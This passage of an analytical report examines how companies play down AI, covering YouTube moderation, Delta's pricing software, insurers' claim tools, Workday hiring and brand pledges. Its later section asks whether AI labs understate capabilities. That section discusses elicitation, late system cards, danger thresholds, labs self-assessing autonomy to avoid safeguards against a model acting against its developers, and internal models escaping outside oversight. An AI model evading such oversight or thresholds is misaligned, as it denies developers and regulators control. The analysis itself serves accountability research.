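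Those emails could explain some of the instant refusals, but not refusals of a first appeal. Speed alone doesn't prove that a machine decided, because a person can recognise obvious spam in a minute. But nobody can assess a channel with hundreds of videos in that time, so a "manual review" that short may have involved little more than clicking a button.

YouTube probably has enough staff to read appeals against channel terminations, though that doesn't show that staff read them. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* gives a total for 2025 that averages about 33,000 a day. If one creator in 20 appealed, YouTube would receive roughly 1,600 appeals a day. In its EU report, YouTube listed 6,024 moderators who don't work in a particular language, in addition to those who do. Those 6,024 alone would each have about one appeal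 to read every four days.

YouTube told creators that automation makes many of the initial decisions, so it isn't hiding AI moderation in general. It disputes the role of AI in particular mistakes and in appeals, where an admission would be most embarrassing. The public evidence doesn't show that those denials are false. YouTube hasn't published how many terminations it reverses on appeal. That figure, together with the time reviewers spend on each case, would be much more informative than further assurances from the company.

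### What a wrong label costs

A user who appeals needs to know what went wrong. The user should explain the context if a model mistook a history lesson for propaganda, but argue about the rule if a trained reviewer understood the context and still found a violation. YouTube allows only one appeal for each terminated channel, so a creator who guesses wrong can't try the other argument.

In October 2026 YouTube began testing a gentler procedure for some channels it was about to close for spam. According to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026), owners get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete every video and keep their subscribers. Even with this extra time, creators would benefit from knowing whether a person had agreed that the videos were spam.

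Recording automated decisions as human can also mislead regulators who compare the error rates of software and moderators. Suppose a platform makes 900 automated decisions, of which 10% are wrong, and 100 human decisions, of which 2% are wrong. If it records half of the automated decisions as human, the automated error rate stays at 10%, but the apparent human rate rises to 8.5% (47 errors in 550 decisions). The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1.5, and the regulator may conclude that replacing the moderators with software would do little harm. If the platform records every decision as human, the regulator sees no automated error rate, and the software's mistakes are counted as the moderators'.

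The accuracy figures in the harmonised reports don't make up for this. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, so by that figure the system missed more than 998 in every 1,000. Both figures can be correct, because if only 1% of videos break the rules, a system that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. But YouTube relies on automation to find harmful videos, so a recall this low suggests that it may have been measuring something unusual. Facebook reported a recall of 52% and X nearly 99%, but a regulator can't conclude that X's system is better without knowing how each company calculated its figure.

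The law also requires these figures for each official EU language, since a system may work well in English and badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, which doesn't separate the results by language in a country like Belgium, which has three official languages.

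## How do companies play down AI in products sold to businesses and consumers?

Companies that sell software usually gain from mentioning AI, while a platform that has just deleted someone's video has little to gain from it. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2026) describes AI as one of the most powerful terms in marketing, able to raise a company's valuation and attract customers. Its paper, *AI Washing: The Latest False Advertising Battleground*, warns private equity investors about companies that overstate their AI. For example, the SEC charged a founder who had raised money for a supposed AI product when contract workers were doing the job.

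A missing AI label is poor evidence that a company is understating its AI, because companies also have harmless reasons to leave the label out. One is the risk of claiming too much. Debevoise advises companies to have lawyers and engineers review their AI claims, and a cautious reviewer may remove "AI-powered" where the software only just qualifies. The phrase may also no longer work as marketing, as Drofa (2026) suggests in *Everyone is now an AI company. But here’s the real challenge*.

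A company may also play down AI to one audience while promoting it to another. Airline pricing software, for example, has at least four audiences: the airlines that buy it, their investors, officials, and passengers, who see only a fare.

### What Delta told investors and senators

Delta Air Lines is a well-documented example because it described the same software, made by the Israeli company Fetcherr, to investors and to US senators in the same month. Airlines traditionally have one team that sets a grid of fares and another that decides which of those fares are on sale at any moment. Delta wants to merge the two jobs so that a system generates one price for each request, according to Leff's *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026).

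In November 2024, Delta told investors that it was using Fetcherr's system on about 1% of its network. In July 2025, Glen Hauenstein, then its president, said the share had reached about 3% of the domestic network and that the goal was 20% by the end of the year. "We like what we see. We like it a lot," he added, according to an AlphaStreet transcript.

Later that month, three Democratic senators wrote to Delta. Axios' *Senators raise alarm over Delta's AI pricing plan* (2025) reported that they feared fares would rise to each customer's "pain point". Delta's chief external affairs officer, Peter Carter, replied on 31 July. In *Delta responds to misinformation around AI pricing*, Carter (2025) wrote that Delta had never used, and did not plan to use, "individualized prices based on personal data".

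Members of Congress later collected some of the other descriptions. A December letter from Sen. Warner's office (2025) quotes a post on Fetcherr's blog, and a November letter from Rep. Chuy García's office (2025) quotes Hauenstein.

| Audience | How the company described the software |
|---|---|
| Airlines that might buy it (Fetcherr, December 2024) | Pricing that considers "customer lifetime value" and "past purchase behaviors" |
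| Investors (Delta, November 2024) | A "super analyst" and an offer to "you, the individual" |
| Senators (Delta, July 2025) | A "decision-support tool" that uses aggregated data |
| Listeners to an airline podcast (Delta, 2026) | "Augmented intelligence" |

Delta's two accounts conflict less on personal data than they seem to. A system can calculate a new price for each request from the route, the date and the number of empty seats. That price is individual in that it is calculated for one shopper at one moment, but it needn't depend on anything about the shopper. Some of Carter's supporting points are easy to check, such as the claim that anyone can compare fares on Delta's website without signing in. Fetcherr's blog post is weak evidence against Delta, because it advertised what the software could do for any airline, and Carter said that Delta gives Fetcherr no personal information.

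Leff argues that Delta told Congress what it was doing at the time but avoided the question of what it would do later. That's a little unfair, since Carter also denied having plans for individualised prices. But his denial covered only prices based on personal data, and the letter didn't define that term. A price that depends on the shopper's device, the sales channel and the behaviour of similar shoppers could count as based on personal data or not, depending on the definition. The House members asked Delta for its definition, and whether it sets individualised prices using any data, "personal" or not. The condition is also easily dropped, as in the headline of the Reuters story by Shepardson (2025), *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI*.

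The two accounts are harder to reconcile on who sets the price. According to Leff, Delta began by letting Fetcherr's system control a small share of its domestic seats, and the attraction was that it could keep learning and repricing while analysts slept. Carter told the senators that the system "simply provides informed insights" to analysts, who "oversee and fine-tune" its recommendations. Both accounts could be true if the system changes prices by itself within limits analysts set, but most people would take Carter's wording to mean an analyst looks at each recommendation.

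At Delta's scale, analysts are unlikely to check every price the system recommends. Carter wrote that tens of millions of fares are on sale at any given time. If the system recommended new prices for 3% of 20 million fares, 200 analysts would have 3,000 recommendations each to check. At 20%, they would have 20,000 each, and Delta files fares several times a day. The number of analysts is a guess, and Delta's percentages may refer to routes or seats instead of fares, but people could not read every recommendation under any plausible figures. To learn what "oversee" means in practice, we would need answers to two questions the House members asked, which were whether Delta accepts the recommendations by default and whether it automates any of its pricing completely.

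Delta therefore mostly answered different questions for investors and senators. Investors wanted to know what the software might earn, and Carter mainly told the senators what data it didn't use. He also disclosed the AI to the senators, calling the pricing system "AI powered" and volunteering that Delta was evaluating AI for reservations, maintenance and crew scheduling. The letter probably understates only how much the software decides, mainly through the word "simply".

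Delta's case also shows the weakness of counting on customers not to listen to earnings calls, because reporters and senators listened. The inquiries have continued. On 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Delta, Walmart and other companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing (ABC News, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others*, 2026). The FTC sent orders to nine companies in all (Wenk, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, 2026).

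In December, passengers filed a class action alleging that Delta and the technology companies Fetcherr and Sabre build customer profiles and use them to set fares. Delta denied the allegation with the same sentence Carter had sent to the senators 16 months earlier, according to Focal News' *Delta Air Lines Hit With Class Action Over AI-Driven Ticket Pricing* (2026).

### "Guide" and "sorting" in health insurance

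A health insurer that uses software to judge claims has more reason than an airline to stress the human role, because patients expect a doctor to be involved. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre, by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices.

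UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide to help it tell families and carers what help a patient may need, and doesn't make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan.

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that the tool overrode doctors. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

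The strongest evidence against the word "guide" comes from internal documents at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. Potter reports that they set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, employees could still have given one patient more time and another less. Even then, naviHealth was using the predictions as more than a guide, because employees risked discipline for departing from them.

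The best-known allegation, that the nH Predict algorithm has a 90% error rate, rests on weak evidence from appeals. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those who did won. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody re-examined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Successful appeals are also common throughout Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health programme for older people. Potter notes that patients won more than 80% of their appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, so a 90% success rate is little evidence about this algorithm in particular.

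The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, and those depend on how UnitedHealth described its process. The plaintiffs argue that their insurance documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians and did not mention AI. If they're right, leaving out the AI was a breach of contract.

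The plaintiffs may soon have better evidence, because in March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

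Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a simple tool that checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers it. If it doesn't, the claim goes into a batch for a company doctor to reject. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

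Cigna says that PxDx is a sorting technology it has used for more than a decade, and that it involves no AI. This may well be true. A program that only compares codes with a list people wrote would fall outside the European Commission's definition of AI, since it doesn't infer anything. Yet *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the lawsuit over PxDx among the year's main healthcare AI cases.

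The plaintiffs allege that doctors signed rejections without reading the patients' files, and that complaint would be much the same whether or not PxDx is AI. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to Potter. If the allegation is true, Cigna has exaggerated the doctors' role rather than understated its AI, and for a patient that could be the more serious misrepresentation.

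### What "decision support" can conceal

Makers of hiring software also say that their products only support decisions. Employers use Workday's software to advertise jobs and to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, after applying for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

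Workday replies that its tools don't make hiring decisions. It says that the AI compares the qualifications in an application with the ones the employer asked for, and that the employer remains in control. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, shows the result as a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. Lin wrote that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether the software works this way. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without deciding whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

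One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated, but it doesn't show whether AI was involved, because an employer can also set a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a particular licence.

Workday's description could be completely accurate and still mislead applicants. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and the software labels 150 of them "strong". Recruiters read only those 150, interview 20 people and hire one. The software has rejected nobody, and a person chose everyone who got an interview. But the other 850 applicants lost their chance because the software didn't label their applications "strong".

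Publishing how often people overrule the software would not be enough to show its influence, because the figure is ambiguous. Recruiters might agree with 95% of the labels because the labels are good, or because they don't have time to disagree. An employer could find out by hiding the labels on a random sample of applications. If recruiters' own conclusions matched 75% of the hidden labels, and they agreed with 95% of the visible ones, then seeing the label changed at least one decision in five.

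Delta could run this test on its analysts, and UnitedHealth could run it on the staff who see nH Predict's estimates. Until a company publishes the results of a similar test, the public can learn from the phrase "decision support" only that a person took part, not whether that person affected the decision. Some hiring laws depend on whether the person did, which gives vendors and employers another reason to favor the phrase.

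### New names for the same feature

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on an airline podcast that trust and governance were important, "and that's why I never refer to AI as artificial". He always calls it "augmented intelligence" because, he said, it will make Delta's people "smarter and better". Leff, who quotes the podcast, sees this as marketing.

Companies seldom explain a change of name so openly, and Bastian's explanation supports the view that he chose "augmented" to make AI sound less threatening. It's less clear that the word makes people underestimate Delta's AI. Bastian kept the abbreviation, and in the same interview he suggested that better decisions could lift Delta's profit margin from 10% to 15%, so listeners had little reason to think Delta used little AI. But they might have thought employees would keep making the decisions, whereas Leff expects machines to take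 over some of them and office jobs to disappear. "Augmented" therefore raises the same problem as "decision support", and the same evidence would resolve it.

Microsoft's changes to Windows are a weaker example. By early 2026, buttons for Copilot, Microsoft's brand of AI assistants, had appeared in many of the small programs that come with Windows. In March the company said it would remove unnecessary ones, starting with programs such as Notepad and Snipping Tool. In a test version of Notepad, it then replaced the Copilot button with a "writing tools" menu that still used AI to rewrite text.

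Microsoft's change looks like an ordinary redesign. The company announced the cutback publicly and presented it as a response to complaints about Windows. "Writing tools" also describes the feature better than "Copilot", which means nothing to people who don't know the brand. Someone who avoids Copilot on principle might still open that menu without realising what it does. Evidence that users didn't recognise the AI, or that Microsoft hoped they wouldn't, could change that conclusion.

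### Pledges not to use AI-generated people

Some consumer brands have promised not to use AI, usually in pictures of people. The Chinese business outlet 深响 (2026), in *从欧莱雅到联合利华*, describes several of these pledges and how the same companies use AI elsewhere.

| Brand | What it rules out | AI uses outside the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| L'Oréal | Realistic AI-generated faces, skin and bodies in public communications | Graphic design, colour correction, skin analysis, personalised formulas, supply chains |
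| Unilever | AI-generated faces and skin to show what a product does | Product research and development |
| Dove (owned by Unilever) | AI-generated faces, and using AI to distort images of women | The same research and development by its parent |
| Aerie | AI and retouching ("100% real") | Not stated, but the promise seems to concern only pictures |

The L'Oréal and Unilever pledges are narrow for a good reason. A cosmetics advertisement with a generated face shows the effect of a cream on skin that doesn't exist, so a ban on such faces protects customers from a false claim about the product. Using AI to adjust a poster's colours or plan deliveries doesn't mislead them in the same way. A total ban would also be hard to keep. Jasper, which sells AI marketing software and so has an interest in a high figure, reports that 91% of marketing teams now use AI routinely.

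Each pledge names the use of AI that it rules out, so neither is an understatement as written. People can still think the pledges rule out more than they do. The headline of 深响's article translates as "From L'Oréal to Unilever: brands are starting to say no to AI", but the article describes L'Oréal's in-house AI platform and the $270 million Unilever spent on a research centre that uses AI. The companies didn't write that headline, and they would be responsible for the misunderstanding only if they encouraged it.

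Aerie, an American clothing brand, made a simpler and riskier promise in October 2025, when it told its social media followers that it used no AI and no retouching. The brand has campaigned against retouched models for more than a decade, so "no AI" clearly refers to its pictures. But taken literally, the words would also cover a chatbot or a program that predicts how many jumpers to order. If Aerie used either, a critic could call the promise false, a charge that L'Oréal's more careful wording avoids.

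The reward for such a promise may be large. Aerie's post got more than 44,000 likes, though these show only that people approved of it. The brand's same-store sales rose 18% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and 深响 partly credits the pledge. One brand's sales in one quarter can't establish that, since new products, prices or weak sales a year earlier could also explain the increase.

Other companies want the same goodwill and have to persuade customers that they deserve it. When Lego advertised its World Cup sets with four famous footballers, it said that people had made the advertisement without AI, and it released behind-the-scenes footage as proof. A truthful denial got the best ratings in the health insurance experiment, so a brand that doesn't use AI has good reason to pay for evidence. If enough brands did so, customers might start to wonder whether those that offered no evidence were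 using AI.

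## Do the leading AI laboratories understate what their models can do?

Unlike Lego, which had to prove that people made its advertisement, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are known to sell AI, but they can still be vague about how capable it is.

A laboratory can leave at least four things unclear: how it built a model, what the model can do, how dangerous those abilities are, and whether it has a stronger unreleased model. A laboratory that is secretive about one of these may be open about another. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. But it did report that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

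Google's 2025 documents are similar. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* describes the training data as a "large-scale, diverse collection" that included web documents, code, images, audio and video, a description that would fit almost any rival's model. *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" but says little about how they work. These descriptions are vague about method, but they don't make either model sound weaker than it is.

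### What a system card should contain

A system card, which some companies call a model card or safety report, is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. It should state which version the developer tested and which tools and safeguards were switched on. If the model refuses to answer questions about making a virus, testers learn that the safeguard works, but not whether the model could answer without it.

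The card should also explain how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer system on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A safety team could accurately report the first number and a sales team the second, but the second matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

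Readers also need to know what result would have counted as dangerous, whether the company set that threshold before testing, and what outside testers found. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers most of this. It is more than 90 pages long and has sections on elicitation, independent testing, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. A long report gives outsiders more to check, though the tests behind it can still be weak.

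### Late cards and the word "frontier"

Several important releases in 2025 had no model card at launch, and people were using two of the models before their cards appeared. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", and published a six-page card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, and did not publish a card until August.

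OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable current models. OpenAI had a reasonable case, because two days later it released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a card. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, which had received a card. Developers building products on GPT-4.1 therefore had no account of its risks comparable to what OpenAI had published about its improvements.

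"Frontier" has no fixed meaning in ordinary use, so a company can apply it where it helps. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of Argon, had the subtitle "our next era of frontier intelligence". A company that uses the word to sell a model can hardly reject it when somebody asks for a safety report. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, because it was comparing GPT-4.1 with its own best model, while its advertising compared it with an older one.

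A dispute in 2026 concerned the contents of a model's card. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that February, as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI's low estimate of the model's autonomy thus spared it the extra safeguards. That isn't evidence that the estimate was wrong, but it is a good reason for outsiders to test it.

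### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best comparison of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many uses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

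The average score was 40. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, with top companies around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports above-average scores for companies that release open models, sell mainly to businesses, write their own transparency reports or have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This doesn't show that signing the code made companies more open, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

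Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell 18 points from 58 in 2024, and that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, made several old ones harder to meet and scored some companies for the first time. Some of the fall in the average must come from these changes. The new indicators could also explain part of Meta's fall, but the newly scored companies can't.

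A low score means that a company disclosed little, not that its models are more capable than people think. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They tended to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but Wan found weaknesses in how they explained their methods, involved outsiders and made results reproducible.

They also said too little about whether test questions had appeared in the training data. A model trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants, so this omission is more likely to hide an exaggeration than an understatement.

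### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gave two descriptions of its progress within two months. In its October 2026 safety report, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI helping researchers design, train and debug its successors.

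| | October safety report | November interview |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has AI made the whole research process significantly faster? | What explains the recent gains and quicker releases? |
| Answer | No | AI-assisted self-improvement was a major factor |
| Other causes mentioned | More computing power and organisational investment | Investments chosen six or seven months earlier |

Both answers can be true because AI can contribute a great deal to progress even when progress is no faster than the year before. Suppose a laboratory's models improved by 10 points last year without AI's help and by 10 points this year with it. If the easy improvements have run out, people alone might have managed only 6 points this year. AI would then account for 4 of this year's 10 points, which surely makes it a major factor, even though progress has not accelerated.

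The word "end-to-end" also matters because writing code takes up only 25–35% of software development, according to Dubach, who writes about technology and business. If the share is 30%, an AI that doubled coding speed would shorten a 100-day project to 85 days. Even if coding took no time, the other work would take 70 days. AI research has further delays, such as training runs that last months.

DeepMind's figures on code can support either a high or a low estimate of how much its AI does. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reported in December 2026 that AI had completed 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September, but that only 11.9% of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous". DeepMind counts a request as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. An executive could therefore say that AI does more than 90% of the coding, while a safety team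 could say that people are still involved in 88% of merge requests.

Google similarly said that AI wrote 75% of its new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Neither percentage measures how much sooner a better model arrives.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what caused the gains. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google had credited Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu later gave self-improvement much more prominence. The interview covered four new models, including one released in November, so he may have been describing later progress. In a Financial Times interview that Al Bayan published in Arabic, he also said that nothing had made the laboratory good overnight, which is closer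 to the October report than the headlines were.

Outside evidence gives the October report some support. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in August that the public record of algorithmic optimisation did not yet show "an appreciable acceleration". METR considered this puzzling, given the excitement about AI-driven optimisation and laboratories' announcements of efficiency gains found by their own tools. But laboratories have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret, so the public record could omit the most important improvements.

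The disagreement extends beyond Google. Experts discussed the automation of AI research at a July 2025 workshop organised by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. Newman, Khan and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see a "mundane extension of existing software tools". A company can use either description without changing the facts.

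The incentives differed too. Alphabet, Google's parent, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. The head of its laboratory had an obvious reason to tell a newspaper that the spending was working. But the safety report helped determine whether Google had crossed its own danger thresholds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Argon's model card lists both AI research thresholds, for automation and acceleration, as not reached.

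Kavukcuoglu most likely stressed the most exciting of several true causes. DeepMind could settle the matter by having randomly chosen teams work without AI for a few weeks and comparing their progress with the other teams'.

### Expert in the advertisement, fallible in the contract

In October 2026, Google offered Argon to the public as a model "built to solve your hardest problems" in another post by Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). OpenAI has made bolder claims. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. In its terms of use at the time, OpenAI told customers not to treat the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice.

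OpenAI relied on its warnings in a libel case. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could produce inaccurate information. The court found that, given those warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had doubted it and soon established that it was false.

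The advertisement and the disclaimer contradict each other less than they seem to, because the advertisement describes what a model can do and the disclaimer concerns how reliably it does it. A model that answers 95% of legal questions correctly may do better than most people would, but it still gets 50 out of every 1,000 wrong. Ordinary software also comes with terms that promise very little. Disclaimers are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is understating what its models can do.

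Contractual warnings about AI errors let a company shift the losses from those errors to its customers. A customer who believes the advertisement will check fewer answers, but under the contract the customer is responsible for checking them. A published error rate for legal or medical questions would be more useful than either comparing the model with a PhD or giving a general warning.

### Why a laboratory might say less

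Competition is a good explanation for why companies keep secret how they build models, and OpenAI gave it as a reason in 2023. But it doesn't explain well why a company would hide what a released model can do, because rivals can buy access and test the model themselves.

Laboratories limit some access for security reasons. Google gave Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, so that they had a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers got the same tool (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google announced the restricted release and promoted the model's cyber abilities, so it wasn't making Argon seem weak. A laboratory could reasonably keep the details of a dangerous test secret while still publishing the result.

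Fear of bad publicity led Google to keep quiet about AI in Project Maven, and it might lead a laboratory to play down danger. But the leaders of these companies now often talk about danger, so reputation probably matters more when a particular model has done something embarrassing.

Safety rules give laboratories a more specific motive to understate. A laboratory that finds a model dangerous may have to add safeguards, delay the release or report to a regulator, and it usually runs the decisive tests itself. If this motive were strong, laboratories would tend to place doubtful cases below the danger threshold, but some have done the reverse. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer rule out the need.

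Laboratories may also not know what their models can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing measurements, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research.

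Impressions aren't a reliable substitute for measurement. Dubach describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI while believing that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is out of date. But the trial shows that skilled people can sincerely misjudge how AI affects their work, and the head of a laboratory could make the same mistake about a whole company.

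Outsiders can't test models that a laboratory keeps to itself, so they can't rule out any of these explanations for those models. Companies do sometimes boast about their internal models, but they choose which ones to announce. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that strong at mathematics for several months.

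Internal models matter even if customers never use them. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Laboratories usually publish a system card when they release a product, so a model could speed up research for months before outsiders read anything about its risks. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that US law should bar laboratories, for 60 to 90 days, from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor. A regulator could enforce such a law only if it knew the model existed.

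### The charge that laboratories exaggerate

Many critics think the laboratories exaggerate both the power and the danger of their models. A warning that a product could threaten humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In *Import AI 407* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that some people consider the industry's warnings "galaxy brained marketing", meaning marketing that is too clever by half. He finds it perplexing that the warnings don't get more attention.

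The critics have a reasonable precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would misuse it. The decision brought the model a lot of publicity. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger turned out to be much smaller than the headlines suggested, but the caution may still have been sincere, since nobody knew in February how people would use the model.

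Critics also suspect a commercial motive behind calls for regulation. ifeng's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) describes the argument that strict rules would create a "regulatory moat", because large companies can afford the lawyers and computing power needed to comply while small rivals and open-source projects can't. The Huxiu article accuses Amodei and Altman of promising investors that AI will be a saviour while warning Congress that it is a grave danger.

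Those two stories are compatible, since a technology can be both very valuable and very dangerous. Both also assume that the technology is powerful. A laboratory that exaggerates its power can therefore gain with investors and legislators at once, unlike the translation agency, whose investors and customers wanted opposite things. Legislators also cannot easily detect the exaggeration if the disaster is always a few years away.

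The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why some of these people have been worried for so long. Altman wrote about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic had a product to sell. Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. A freeze of 60 to 90 days would delay Anthropic's own research, although the delay would do less harm if every competitor had to wait too. Anthropic has also offered outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, according to ifeng. If it follows through, they would be well placed to discover exaggeration.

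Google could be accused of exaggerating what its AI can do in one document or understating it in another. Clark reproduces a 2026 statement, signed by people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", while the October safety report describes "no significant acceleration". Both could be sincere, because the first is a forecast and the second describes what has happened so far.

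Independent testers with full access should find weaker models than the companies describe if laboratories exaggerate, and stronger ones if they understate. For released models, the evidence points more towards exaggeration, because companies advertise their best results and say little about errors or leaked test questions. Understatement is more plausible for internal models and for judgments about whether a model has reached a danger threshold, where a high estimate can bring extra duties and the company does most of the testing.

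## What happens to oversight when a law's reach depends on the firm's own description?

A laboratory that tests its own model against a danger threshold in effect decides which rules apply to it, and many ordinary firms do the same. Most AI laws cover only certain systems, and the firm that sells or uses a system is the first to decide whether the law covers it. A firm that decides the law doesn't apply usually files nothing, so the regulator doesn't know which firms have made that decision.

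A product can escape a regulator's notice without anyone making a false statement to an official. A vendor might call its hiring software "decision support" in its brochures. If its lawyers accept that description, they may conclude that a law on automated decisions doesn't cover the software, so the vendor sends the regulator nothing that could later prove untrue. The lawyers may even be right, because laws are often vague about which products or decisions they cover.

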